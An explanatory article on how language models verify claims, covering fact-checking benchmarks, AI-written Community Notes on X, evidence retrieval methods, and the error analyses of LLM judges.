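# Automated Claim Verification and Evidence Retrieval by Language Models: Benchmark Results and Live Performance

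## What it means to check a claim with a language model

Automated fact-checking uses software to find evidence about a statement, judge whether the evidence supports it, and explain the judgement. Journalists at organisations such as PolitiFact in the United States do this work by hand, and *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) reports that a single statement can take them hours or days. Large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now attempt every step. Since September 2025, automated accounts that use these models have joined human volunteers in writing short notes on misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter).

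A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. On its own, it can answer only from what it learned in training, which stops at some date and includes nothing about a rumour that started this morning. To let it look up newer information, developers describe search tools in its instructions, and the model can then write a search request instead of an answer. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the results to the model's input, and the model either makes another request or finishes. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that allows up to eight rounds of this exchange. Its tools are a general web search, two searches of scholarly papers, and a way to run code for claims that a calculation can settle.

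### One post, from start to finish

Imagine a post about a fictional town: "Disgraceful. Fennbridge council has cut down 4,000 street trees since 2022 and hasn't planted a single one."

The first step is to find the claim, a statement that evidence could show to be true or false. "Disgraceful" is an opinion, so the checker sets it aside. The rest contains two claims, one about felling and one about planting, and one could be true and the other false. In *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) have the model split a complex claim into sub-claims like these before it searches for evidence.

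Guo and colleagues describe two ways to decide whether a post is worth checking. The first is public interest. People would want to know whether "over six million Americans had COVID-19 in January", but not whether "water is wet". The second is whether evidence is available. "I woke up at 7 am today" is a factual statement, but no outsider can collect the evidence to test it. Evidence should be available for the Fennbridge claims, since councils keep records of their trees. Public interest is harder to judge, because residents of the town care and hardly anyone else does. Guo and colleagues note that these judgements vary between social groups and over time, and that a dataset built from journalists' past choices can contain the journalists' biases. On X, users do much of this selection themselves by requesting notes on particular posts.

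The system next searches for evidence, which is information from outside the claim that bears on whether it is true. For Fennbridge, it might find the council's tree register, a local newspaper report about diseased ash trees, and a second angry post repeating the first. Systems differ a good deal in how thoroughly they search. The pipeline of Lin and colleagues takes the title and snippet of the top Google result and has the model extract the useful facts, which is too little evidence to settle a disputed claim reliably. *RW-Post* (2026) describes a more thorough process. The model plans which statements to verify and what to look for. It then gathers text through web search and traces pictures through reverse image search, which would matter if the post included a photograph of felled trunks from another country. It selects the relevant material and gives a verdict with a confidence score,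 and if confidence is low, it repeats the process.

Suppose the register lists 4,000 trees felled and 5,200 planted. The evidence supports the first sub-claim and refutes the second, so the post's overall label, called the verdict, is "refuted". Researchers generally prefer "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" because, as Guo and colleagues explain, in many cases the system doesn't assess whether the evidence is reliable. If the register is wrong, the verdict can be wrong even when the system reasons correctly.

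Two labels do not cover every case. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) uses four: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence. The fourth covers claims on which sources disagree, and also cherry-picking, where a claim is technically true but misleads by leaving out important context. The Fennbridge post would belong there if it had stopped after the 4,000 felled trees. The line between "refuted" and "not enough evidence" can also be hard to draw. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) discusses the claim "Shakira is Canadian" set against a sentence describing her as a Colombian singer. The FEVER team advised annotators to choose "not enough information" because a person can hold two citizenships, although most readers would call the claim refuted.

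The last step is to write the explanation, a short text showing how the evidence leads to the verdict. In this case it might read: "The council's tree register lists 4,000 street trees felled since 2022, most of them diseased, and 5,200 planted," followed by a link. Guo and colleagues expect an explanation to include any assumptions the reasoning needed, so a list of links is not enough. In an example from Schlichtkrull and colleagues, the claim is that 50% of a group had been vaccinated by 1 February, and the evidence shows 33% on 31 January. No source gives the figure for 1 February, so the explanation has to state the assumption that a 17-point jump overnight is unlikely.

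A model can explain a wrong verdict clearly and convincingly, or reach the right verdict through poor reasoning, so *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (Shah, 2026) scores verdicts and explanations separately. A system may also decline to write anything. The note writer that Li and Bakker (2026) ran on X in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* first searches for evidence, then assesses whether it is sufficient to warrant a note.

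### From Wikipedia sentences to live posts

Andreas Vlachos and Sebastian Riedel proposed dividing the task into stages in 2014, before the current models existed. They also published a collection of 106 claims from fact-checking websites, far too few to train a system on. FEVER, which followed four years later, was large enough, with 185,445 claims. It is a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with reference answers on which researchers can compare systems. Annotators wrote the claims from Wikipedia sentences and then altered many of them, for instance by negating them or swapping one name for another. Other annotators labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. For supported and refuted claims, they also recorded the sentences that justified the label, and systems had to return such sentences too. For example, the sentence "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island"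 refutes the claim "Fiji's largest island is Kauai", although it does not mention Fiji.

In 2018, Thorne and colleagues built a simple system to show how hard the task was. It chose the right label for 50.91% of claims, compared with about 33% for guessing. When they also required the right evidence, accuracy fell to 31.87%, and selecting the evidence sentences was the hardest part.

FEVER's weakness is that nobody made its claims in earnest. AVeriTeC, from 2023, contains 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated, with evidence from the open web. Schlichtkrull and colleagues designed it to avoid faults they saw in earlier collections of real claims. Some of those claims made no sense without the article they came from; "unemployment is rising", for example, needs a place and a date. In other collections the evidence did not justify the label, or it dated from after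 the claim, so that a system could in effect look up the answer. For AVeriTeC, annotators filled in missing context and searched only for documents from before the claim, though Schlichtkrull and colleagues call the date limit approximate. A new annotator then gave a verdict from the collected evidence alone. If it differed from the previous annotator's verdict, others repeated the work, and the claim was discarded if they still disagreed.

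Both benchmarks test systems offline, on claims that people have already checked. Language models moved to live posts through Community Notes, X's system for attaching short, sourced notes to posts. In June 2025, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposed that language models and people both submit notes to the same pool, but that only people rate them. Three of the paper's nine authors worked on Community Notes at X, which acted on the idea in July 2025 by announcing a public interface through which anyone can build an AI note writer, an automated account that proposes notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first AI note writer was admitted on 2 September 2025. In February 2026 X added collaborative notes, in which its own model, Grok, drafts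 a note and revises it in response to volunteers' ratings and suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) examines this feature.

The use of AI to write Community Notes on X grew quickly. In June 2026, one AI writer produced 52% of all the notes the platform showed to the public. That figure comes from Miller and colleagues, the Community Notes team that runs the AI writer.

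### Community Notes from the user's side

Community Notes started in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch, with 500 participants on its first day and its notes kept on a separate site. In *The Making of Community Notes*, an interview with the people who built it, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues recall wanting something faster than professional fact-checking and more widely trusted than a company's own rulings. They avoid the phrase "fact check". A public note appears with the line "Readers added context they thought people might want to know" and no "false" label, so readers draw their own conclusion.

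Any user can request a note on a post, but only volunteers who sign up as contributors can rate notes, and they have to earn the ability to write them. According to X's guide for developers, a note can be up to 280 characters long and must link to a source. Its author stays anonymous. Other contributors rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and can tick reasons such as "incorrect information" or biased language. An algorithm then checks for agreement between people who have usually disagreed in their past ratings. A simple majority is not enough, so a note that only one political camp likes is normally not shown on the post.

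At any moment a note has one of three statuses:

- **Needs more ratings.** Raters have reached no consensus. Only contributors can see the note, as Mohammadi et al. (2026) illustrate, and most notes never leave this status.
- **Rated helpful.** Enough raters with differing views found the note helpful, and X shows it to everyone beneath the post.
- **Rated not helpful.** Raters have rejected the note, and the public does not see it.

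A note's status can change as ratings come in. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes a note on a post alleging that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine disguised as vitamin shots, a claim with no credible evidence. The note reached "rated helpful" after about three hours. The account behind the post then asked its roughly 160,000 subscribers on the messaging service Telegram to vote the note down. About a day later, the note had returned to "needs more ratings" and was no longer visible to the public.

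AI writers can write notes in this system but cannot rate them. Raters see a label on AI-generated notes, and the same algorithm processes ratings for AI and human notes. X's staff also have no say over individual notes. According to X's help page, its teams cannot edit notes, and X does not remove a post because of a note unless the post breaks its rules. Li and colleagues base their case for AI writers on this arrangement, arguing that people trust notes because of who evaluates them, regardless of who drafts them.

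Other platforms have since built their own versions. Meta's *Community Notes* covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It is fully live only in the United States, where Meta has ended its programme with professional fact-checkers, and Meta is testing it in 16 Latin American countries. The US midterm elections of November 2026 were the first nationwide vote since that change, and *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that the volunteers behaved differently from professionals. TikTok opened its equivalent, Footnotes, to nearly 80,000 US contributors in July 2025 and kept its fact-checking programme (Presser, 2025, *Rolling out TikTok Footnotes in the US*). YouTube's system differs most from X's because users write the notes but outside evaluators, who also assess its search results, rate them (YouTube, *Write notes on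 videos*).

### Correct, helpful and in time

Suppose an AI writer proposes the note about Fennbridge's trees. Whether its verdict is correct depends on what happened to the trees, not on how many votes the note receives. Benchmarks assess whether a system's verdicts are correct by comparing them with reference answers.

Only ratings can show whether readers of differing views find a note helpful, and the Kennedy note was a sound correction that lost its standing. Li and colleagues worry about the opposite failure, in which a model tuned to earn high ratings might learn to write persuasive notes that are wrong. Baxter, who led the early work on the algorithm, is more confident, and holds that people who disagree about most things tend to agree on a note only when it is very accurate. A study by Allen and others, cited by Miller and colleagues, offers some support for this. It found that 97%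 of the notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate, but it covered only one subject, on which authoritative sources are plentiful.

Notes also need to appear in time, and on the posts that need them. Miller and colleagues cite work by Slaughter and others, who measured a 46% drop in reposts once a note was attached, but a note can't prevent the reposts that came before it. Many posts get no note at all. In October 2026 a study found that Community Notes had failed to flag the vast majority of the false claims it examined about the US midterms, including some that X's owner, Elon Musk, had promoted, according to eNCA's *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Even if every note on a platform were accurate and welcomed by readers of all views, most false posts could still have no note.

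## How systems search for evidence

Retrieval takes a claim and returns a short list of passages from a much larger body of text. That text may be the open web or an evidence store (a fixed collection of documents that researchers assemble for a test). The judge is the model call that then reads the passages alongside the claim and returns a verdict.

Evidence can be relevant to a claim without being sufficient to settle it, and settling a claim often takes several passages. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba et al., 2026) illustrates this with an invented claim: "The founder of Acme was born in France." Settling it takes three facts: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France. A search for the claim's own words will probably find the first, which mentions Acme. The third shares only the word "France" with the claim, and nothing in the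 claim indicates that Alder matters. A system could therefore return ten relevant passages about Acme and its founder and still have no basis for a verdict.

### Matching words and matching meanings

The standard formula for keyword search is BM25, which scores each passage on the words it shares with the query. Rare words count for more than common ones, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and long passages lose points because they are more likely to contain the query's words by chance. For the claim about Fennbridge's trees, "Fennbridge" would count for far more than "council". BM25 is fast and good at matching names and figures, but it would miss a report that the town had "put in 5,200 saplings" if the report never used the claim's words.

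Embeddings address that weakness. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text (768 numbers in the system of Pavlíček and colleagues), and a model learns to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The system also makes an embedding of the claim and picks the passages whose embeddings are closest to it. This would find the passage about saplings. It might also return a report on tree-felling in another town, which is similar in meaning but useless as evidence.

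Since the two methods fail on different passages, many systems run both and merge the results. Their scores are on different scales, so the usual method, reciprocal rank fusion, ignores the scores and uses only each passage's position in each list:

score = sum of 1/(60 + rank)

Suppose one passage comes 1st in the keyword list and 20th in the embedding list. Its score is 1/61 + 1/80 = 0.0289. Another comes 5th in both and scores 1/65 + 1/65 = 0.0308, so it wins. The constant 60 makes first place worth only about a third more than twentieth, and agreement between the lists therefore counts for more than one very high position. If each list stops at 40 passages, a passage that comes last in both (0.0200) beats one that tops a single list and is missing from the other (0.0164). That is a drawback when only one of the methods can find the decisive passage. (Pavlíček and colleagues count ranks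 from zero, which shifts the scores slightly but leaves the order in these examples unchanged.)

The last step is reranking. Software computes the embeddings of stored passages before it receives the claim. A reranker instead processes the claim and one passage together and scores the pair. This is more precise but too slow for millions of passages, so the reranker scores only a shortlist. In the system of Pavlíček and colleagues, the shortlist has up to 40 passages, or 70 in one variant, and the judge receives at most eight. Because the reranker compares every passage with the original claim, it can give a low rank to a passage that matters only as an intermediate step, such as one stating that Alder is in France.

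Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *HerO at AVeriTeC*, measured how much a second stage improves retrieval. Their system, HerO, first uses BM25 to pick 10,000 sentences from the store, then uses embeddings to reorder them and keeps ten. BM25 alone scored 0.187 and the two stages together scored 0.260 on a 0-to-1 measure of word overlap with answers written by human annotators. Retrieval took six of the 6.6 hours that HerO needed for 500 claims.

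The size of the retrieved unit matters too. *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2025) compared single sentences with whole documents for the system's successor. Ten sentences recovered 37.4% of the facts in the reference evidence, which annotators had marked as settling the claim. Ten documents recovered 52.2%, though some gain was to be expected because they contain far more text. Summarising the documents lowered the figure to 48.7%, and rewriting each summary as an answer to a question raised it to 55.6%.

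### Deciding what to search for

The simplest policy is to search once, with the claim as the query. HerO first uses a language model to write eight imaginary passages from a fact-checking article about the claim, then adds them to the query. The passages may be wrong, but HerO uses them only for their vocabulary and does not pass them to the judge. An imaginary article on Fennbridge might mention a "tree register" or "replacement saplings", words that real evidence would also contain. The technique raised HerO's overlap score from 0.260 to 0.280, a much smaller gain than reordering produced. It would do little for the Acme claim, because a model with no information about Mira can only guess the founder's name.

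Another approach is to break the claim into questions. InFact, which won the 2024 AVeriTeC competition, works through six stages, from interpreting the claim to justifying the verdict. *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) reports that InFact writes up to ten questions, looks for an answer to each in the store and combines the answers into a verdict. InFact adapts *DEFAME* (2024), a system that plans its searches as it goes. Listing questions makes the system less likely to leave part of a claim unchecked. But if it writes the whole list before it searches, the list can't include "Which country is Alder in?", because Alder hasn't come up yet.

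Claims like this need questions that depend on earlier answers. Papelo, another entrant in 2024, asks follow-up questions about whatever is still missing, and its developer reported that this worked better than writing all the questions at once. Pavlíček and colleagues built a stricter version. Their program first asks who founded Acme and requires a quotation from a source that gives the name. It puts the name "Mira" into the next question only after checking the quotation, because a wrong name would make every later search look for the wrong person.

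All these methods have to decide when to stop searching. *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024) combines that decision with the search. In each round, the model reads the claim and the evidence so far, then gives a verdict if it is confident and writes another query if not. In the first round it has no evidence, so any verdict comes from memory. After a set number of rounds, it must give a verdict. Run on GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model at the time, FIRE matched the accuracy of other systems while cutting model costs by a factor of 7.6 and search costs by a factor of 16.5.

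The model often repeated nearly identical queries, even when instructed to look for something new. Stopping after two similar queries cut the search cost for 631 claims from $0.44 to $0.29 without hurting accuracy. Forcing the model to search at least once nearly doubled the cost and did not improve its verdicts. Xie and colleagues conclude that most of their claims were easy enough to judge without much searching. The claims came from chatbot answers and often concerned common knowledge. On two of the three final test sets, GPT-4o did about as well without searching.

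*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tests the same idea on harder claims. A second round of searching raised accuracy on AVeriTeC from 38.1% to 47.6% but lowered it on climate claims from 60.0% to 56.4%. The samples were small, so this means six more correct verdicts out of 63 on AVeriTeC and two fewer out of 55 on climate claims. Some of the gain may also come from the extra text, since the second round returned eight passages and the single search returned three.

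### Agents that choose their own tools

An agent has several tools and picks one at each step. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* instructs its agent to begin with the general web search and use its scholarly and code tools when the claim needs them. The agent in *Multi-Sourced, Multi-Agent Evidence Retrieval for Fact-Checking* (2026) starts from a knowledge graph, a database of links such as "Mira – founded – Acme". If the links don't settle the claim, the agent follows more of them or searches the web. The graph suits claims that need several linked facts, provided it covers the people and places involved. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) gives agents written guidance based on the skills of human fact-checkers. The guidance ranks sources in four tiers, explains when to stop searching, and requires the agent to look for evidence against the conclusion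 it is leaning towards.

Developers can also train a model to search well. In *OpenFC*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to search, open a page or stop, with at most 30 searches and page visits per claim. In the main stage of training, a correct verdict earned one point, and a short search earned up to 0.15 more. This bonus halved for every two steps beyond the shortest successful attempt at the same claim. Attempts with three steps or fewer earned no bonus, so the model could not get it by stopping immediately. On one benchmark, this stage cut the share of searches and page visits that were exact repeats from 8.27% to 0.19%.

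Across six benchmarks, the trained model averaged 70.4% accuracy with about nine steps per claim. The untrained model with the same tools averaged 50.6%, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4, using its own web search, averaged 65.0%. The trained model's lead over GPT-5.4 comes almost entirely from the three benchmarks that also supplied training claims. On the other three, the trained model averaged 56.7% and GPT-5.4 averaged 56.1%. Searching raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on AVeriTeC from 53.4% to 77.0% but lowered it on a set of health claims from 61.5% to 55.9%.

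### How the open web differs from a fixed store

A fixed store gives every system the same text to search, so researchers can repeat a test and compare results. The store for AVeriTeC holds about 1,000 web documents per claim, half of them 28 sentences or shorter, according to *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024). The people who built the store did part of the search when they chose those documents. The store is still incomplete. Pavlíček and colleagues examined 99 claims for which annotators had cited web pages, and found all the cited pages in the store for 39 claims and none for 33. Other documents in the store may contain the same facts as the missing pages.

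On the open web, a system sees the pages that a search engine returns, and these change from day to day. Some websites also block automated visitors. Tests on old claims must exclude later pages that reveal the answer. The 2024 AVeriTeC competition let entrants use either a search engine or the organisers' document store (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*). Putta and colleagues search the live web but discard pages published after the claim. Wang and colleagues also discard undated pages and block fact-checking sites.

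Results from open search depend heavily on the set-up. Putta and colleagues report 76.4% accuracy on AVeriTeC for their system, ClaimCheck, using a small Qwen model. When Wang and colleagues ran ClaimCheck with GPT-5.1, it reached 47.4%. The change of model may explain part of the gap, because Putta and colleagues had tuned their instructions for Qwen. When they switched to an OpenAI model other than GPT-5.1, accuracy fell to 67.0% on a sample of 100 claims.

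In commercial products, the model may also answer without using its search tool. *Sources of Truth* (2026) sent several models 380 requests each for mental health information, with a search tool available. GPT-5.4-mini used the tool in 50.3% of requests, while Gemini 3.5 Flash returned search data in 88.2%. When GPT-5.4-mini did not search, its answers averaged more than 1,300 characters and included no sources.

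### Finding and citing the right source

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how well chatbots with search answer questions about fresh news. Over 14 days in February 2026, they asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions in six languages. Each question was based on a BBC article from the same day. The best chatbot, Gemini 3 Flash, answered 95.6% correctly, and the average was 88.1%. With search switched off, accuracy fell to between 51% and 61%. Accuracy also dropped by about 16 points when the researchers removed the answer options from one day's questions, so the multiple-choice format somewhat inflated the scores.

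They then sorted the 1,497 errors by cause, using three language models as classifiers. In 38.8% of cases the chatbot had found nothing useful, and in 32.7% it had found a source on the right topic but with different details. Only 3.3% came from misreading the correct source. All three classifiers agreed on just over half of the errors, so the exact shares are uncertain, but search failures were far more common than misreadings. Search failures include those caused by the model's own badly worded queries.

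Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, averaging 79.3%, compared with 89–91% in the other languages. The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi, but their searches tended to turn up English sources, and they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. One question was about India's share of the world's merchant sailors. The BBC Hindi article gave 7%, English sources gave 10–12%, and the chatbots answered from the English ones. A fact-checker that did the same could wrongly reject an accurate post by citing a genuine source about a slightly different quantity.

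Models that scored 88–96% on ordinary questions scored only 19–70% on questions with a false detail added, and the weakest accepted the false detail 64% of the time. This is a concern for fact-checking, where false statements are the normal input, although a system told to check a statement may catch false details more often than a chatbot told to answer a question.

GPT-5 cited a source in more of its answers than Gemini 3 Pro (97.8% against 84.7%) but got fewer right (85.0% against 93.7%). For *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put 11,200 questions from expert forums to ten search-enabled models and compared 761,495 citations with the pages they pointed to. In 30.6% of cases the page did not support the sentence that cited it, usually because the stated fact was not on the page. In 27.1% the source was a poor type for the subject, such as a personal blog on a medical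 question.

Models that chose unsuitable sources less often tended to misrepresent their sources more often. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources 8.0% of the time and misrepresented its sources 42.3% of the time, while the figures for Anthropic's Claude Haiku were 30.1% and 12.3%. Models from the same company had similar error patterns, which Seo and colleagues attribute largely to the search engine behind them. On a question about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion, but Anthropic's cited the US National Institutes of Health while Google's and Perplexity's cited marketing blogs.

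A language model made these classifications too, and it agreed well with human annotators on samples of 200. The researchers could download pages from only 58% of the cited addresses. They expect the missing pages, many of them forum posts, to be worse than average, so the results may overstate the quality of the citations. Incomplete downloads could have the opposite effect by making a sound citation look unsupported. Between 2.1% and 15.5% of citations, depending on the model, led to pages that no longer existed. One linked to the official US climate assessment at a government address that had closed months earlier.

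These rates come from general questions, so they do not measure how often AI-written Community Notes cite sources poorly. But a note with the right verdict can still link to a source that does not support it.

### Damaged evidence and other languages

Search can also return text that is incomplete, altered or in a language the model handles poorly. Shah tested these conditions directly by supplying the evidence. The test used 190 claims in each of four languages: English, German, Greek and Romanian. The evidence for each claim was a professional fact-checking article from which a language model had removed any sentence that gave away the verdict. Two small models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, then judged the claims. With undamaged evidence, their accuracy was:

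| Claims | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80.0% | 58.4% |
| German | 70.5% | 63.7% |
| Greek | 24.7% | 46.8% |
| Greek, machine-translated into English | 64.2% | 51.1% |
| Romanian | 17.9% | 34.2% |
| Romanian, machine-translated into English | 50.5% | 42.6% |

Translation helped Llama a great deal and Qwen less, but neither model matched its English score. The languages can be compared only roughly because their mix of labels differed. No claims were labelled "supported", and 181 of the 190 English claims were labelled "refuted", so a program that always answered "refuted" would have scored 95% in English. In German, 81 claims had labels other than "refuted". Shah describes scoring only the refuted claims, but the percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 190, so the German figures are hard to interpret.

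Shah then damaged the evidence in four ways: deleting random sentences, deleting the sentences closest to the claim, replacing sentences with unrelated ones, and changing details in the sentences closest to the claim. Each method had a milder version, which affected 40% of the targeted sentences, and a severe one, which affected 70%. Replacing sentences with unrelated ones lowered accuracy the least. The milder version reduced Llama's German accuracy from 70.5% to 66.8%, while the milder version of random deletion reduced it to 49.5%. Accuracy fell furthest when details were changed, with Llama's English accuracy dropping from 80.0% to 22.1% in the milder version and 16.8% in the severe one.

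Shah takes this as a sign that such models fail worst under the conditions that real misinformation campaigns create. However, if someone edits the evidence so that it no longer contradicts the claim, a model that reads it faithfully should stop answering "refuted", and the test counts that as an error. Two larger models rated how well each explanation used the evidence supplied, and under the severe edits one of them lowered Llama's English score only from 19 to 15.5 out of 25. The quality of Llama's reasoning fell much less than the accuracy of its verdicts, which suggests that many of the wrong answers followed from the altered text.

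## How a model turns evidence into a verdict

After the search, the judge chooses a label. It can choose the wrong one even when it has every fact it needs, partly because the labels are harder to tell apart than they look.

### The four verdicts

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba et al., 2026) discusses a claim that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP. The evidence put the share at 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%. None of these figures is compatible with 24%, so the verdict is "refuted". If the only figure available were 10% for a year two decades earlier, the verdict would be "not enough evidence", because the share might have changed since. A refutation needs a fact that can't be true if the claim is true, so a lack of supporting evidence isn't enough.

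A verdict of "Conflicting evidence" requires some evidence for the claim and some against it. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a US politician's 2020 statement that the country had reduced greenhouse gas emissions in previous years. Emissions fell from 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017, but then rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018.

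"Supported" requires evidence for the whole claim. Pavlíček and colleagues tell their judge to label a claim "refuted" if any part of it is contradicted, and "not enough evidence" if there is evidence for only some of its parts. The judge should use "conflicting evidence" only when sources contradict each other on the same point and nothing, such as a later correction, settles the matter. AVeriTeC's definition of "conflicting evidence" also includes cherry-picking, so a judge that follows these instructions closely will get some AVeriTeC claims wrong.

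People disagree about the labels too. Schlichtkrull and colleagues asked new annotators to repeat the work on 100 AVeriTeC claims. Agreement on the verdict was 0.619, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With four labels, that means the new verdict matched the original on about 71% of the claims. Some verdicts counted as a system's errors are therefore differences of judgement.

### From the judge's reply to the final verdict

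In the study that supplied the Acme example, Pavlíček and colleagues give the judge the claim and up to 16,000 characters of retrieved text. The judge labels each passage as supporting or refuting the claim and gives a confidence level. It also lists the passages it relies on, estimates how much of the claim they cover, and writes a short justification.

An ordinary program then checks this reply against four validation rules:

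- A verdict of "supported" or "refuted" needs at least one passage that the judge marked as pointing the same way, with a confidence of 0.6 or more.
- "Supported" also needs the judge to report that the evidence covers what the claim asserts.
- If the judge marked passages as pointing in opposite directions, the verdict must be "conflicting evidence", and that verdict needs passages on both sides.
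- If the claim contains a reporting word such as "said" or "declared", a second model call checks whether the sources establish who said what, and when.

When a verdict breaks a rule, the program replaces it with "not enough evidence". The idea is that a system should not assert anything it can't trace to a passage.

This process failed on the FEVER claim that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found the right sentence, which describes the holiday as honouring exactly those contributions. In its written reasoning, the judge concluded that the claim was refuted, and it marked the sentence as refuting it, but it entered "supported" in the verdict field. The program looked for a supporting passage, found none, and changed the verdict to "not enough evidence".

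The rule caught a real contradiction but could only abstain. The same error occurred on four other claims in the test, where the reasoning pointed to "refuted" but the verdict was "supported". If the program had taken the verdict from the judge's marks on the passages, it would have got all five right.

### Errors with the evidence in hand

The test behind this example used 293 claims: 100 from FEVER, 93 from FEVER 2.0 (a follow-up with claims written to cause errors in fact-checking systems) and 100 from AVeriTeC. The judge was Qwen 3.5 9B, an open model with nine billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Pavlíček and colleagues first had the system search very small evidence stores built from the reference evidence. FEVER and FEVER 2.0 each had a store of about 50 Wikipedia passages, and each AVeriTeC claim had a store holding only the annotators' questions and answers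 about it. Almost any search would succeed in stores this small, so the remaining errors had to come from later steps.

A single search retrieved all the reference evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. (The other 65 were Wikipedia claims labelled "not enough evidence", which have no reference evidence.) The system still made 62 errors on those 228 claims, and in 56 of these errors the judge had been given all the reference evidence.

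The most common error was to answer "not enough evidence" when the correct label was "supported" or "refuted". This happened with 34 claims, 33 of which had complete evidence. The judge itself abstained on 15 of those 33. On the other 18 it chose a different verdict, which was correct for ten of them, but the rules overturned it.

The rule about reporting words did the most harm, blocking ten verdicts across the whole test, seven of which were correct. One of the blocked verdicts refuted a claim that the first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County "had been declared" by 11 March 2020. A source showed no confirmed cases on that date, but the word "declared" triggered the rule. In another case, the claim was that 35% of revenue "goes to states" in Nigeria, and the program mistook "states" for a verb.

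On AVeriTeC, the four rules together reduced correct verdicts from 71 to 65. A program that always answered "refuted" would have scored 66 without recognising any true claims. The rules made almost no difference on the two Wikipedia sets. Pavlíček and colleagues do not recommend dropping them, since a verdict that nobody can trace to a source is of little use to a reader. They recommend recording the verdict before and after the rules are applied, because the final accuracy figure made it look as though the judge alone was abstaining too often.

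The judge's 15 abstentions mostly reflect a stricter standard of proof than the annotators used. In one case, the evidence described *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a science-fiction film, and the judge did not treat this as refuting the claim that it was a horror film, which is defensible because a film can be both. In four others, according to the evidence, the claim came from a satirical or fabricated news site. The judge's stated reason for abstaining was that the passages did not address whether the event had happened, but a human fact-checker would normally treat such an origin as decisive. These explanations are tentative because Anthropic's model Claude proposed the categories after inspecting the replies, and no human checked them independently.

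### The same claims against full collections

Pavlíček and colleagues then ran the same system on full collections: 20.8 million Wikipedia passages, and an average of about 730 archived web documents for each AVeriTeC claim. They also tried more elaborate search methods, including an agent that chose its own search tools. The table shows the share of correct verdicts.

| Claims | Small stores, one search | Full collections, one search | Full collections, agent |
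|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 81.0% | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| FEVER 2.0 | 74.2% | 57.0% | 51.6% |
| AVeriTeC | 65.0% | 36.0% | 42.0% |

With one search, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. The agent made eight to eleven model calls per claim, compared with about one for the simple system, and did not recover the loss. Its gains on FEVER and AVeriTeC are weak evidence that it is better, because rerunning the unchanged simple system changed its accuracy by two to five points. On 714 new Wikipedia claims, the agent scored 54.2% and the simple system 55.7%. A method that asked the model whether the evidence was sufficient, and searched again if not, gained one to four points in a more tightly controlled rerun.

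The cause of the errors also changed. The simple system now made 90 errors on claims with reference evidence. In 37 cases some of that evidence was missing from the collection, and in 28 the search failed to find it. In only 20 cases did the system have all the reference evidence and still make an error. For AVeriTeC, however, the researchers could check only whether the system had received a passage from each cited page, not whether it was the relevant passage.

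The drop on AVeriTeC reflects evidence that is harder to interpret as well as harder to find. The small stores held short answers that annotators had written after investigating the claim, while the full collections held raw text from web pages.

On the Wikipedia claims, nearly all the loss came from the 65 labelled "not enough evidence". The system got 49 of them right with the small stores and only 14 with the full collection. The small stores often contained nothing on the subject, which made abstaining easy. The full collection nearly always contained something related, and the judge then tended to give a firm verdict. So the model, which abstained too often when it had sufficient evidence, abstained too rarely when its evidence was merely on topic. Nobody checked these firm verdicts against the passages, so some may have been justified.

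### What a small model can show

Results from a nine-billion-parameter model show that different failures can produce the same wrong answer, and that recording each step distinguishes them. This applies to a system built on any model, but the results can't be used to estimate how often the strongest models make these mistakes.

Pavlíček and colleagues gave the same passages to ten judges with 9 to 122 billion parameters to find out whether the mistakes were peculiar to one model. All ten answered "not enough evidence" on some of the 215 claims that should have been "supported" or "refuted", from 17 claims for the nine-billion-parameter model to 82 for the judge with the most. The judges themselves made 391 of these 476 abstentions, and the rules produced the rest. Eight of the ten judges sometimes gave a verdict that contradicted all of their confident marks on the passages, as in the Labor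 Day case. The 122-billion-parameter model did so four times.

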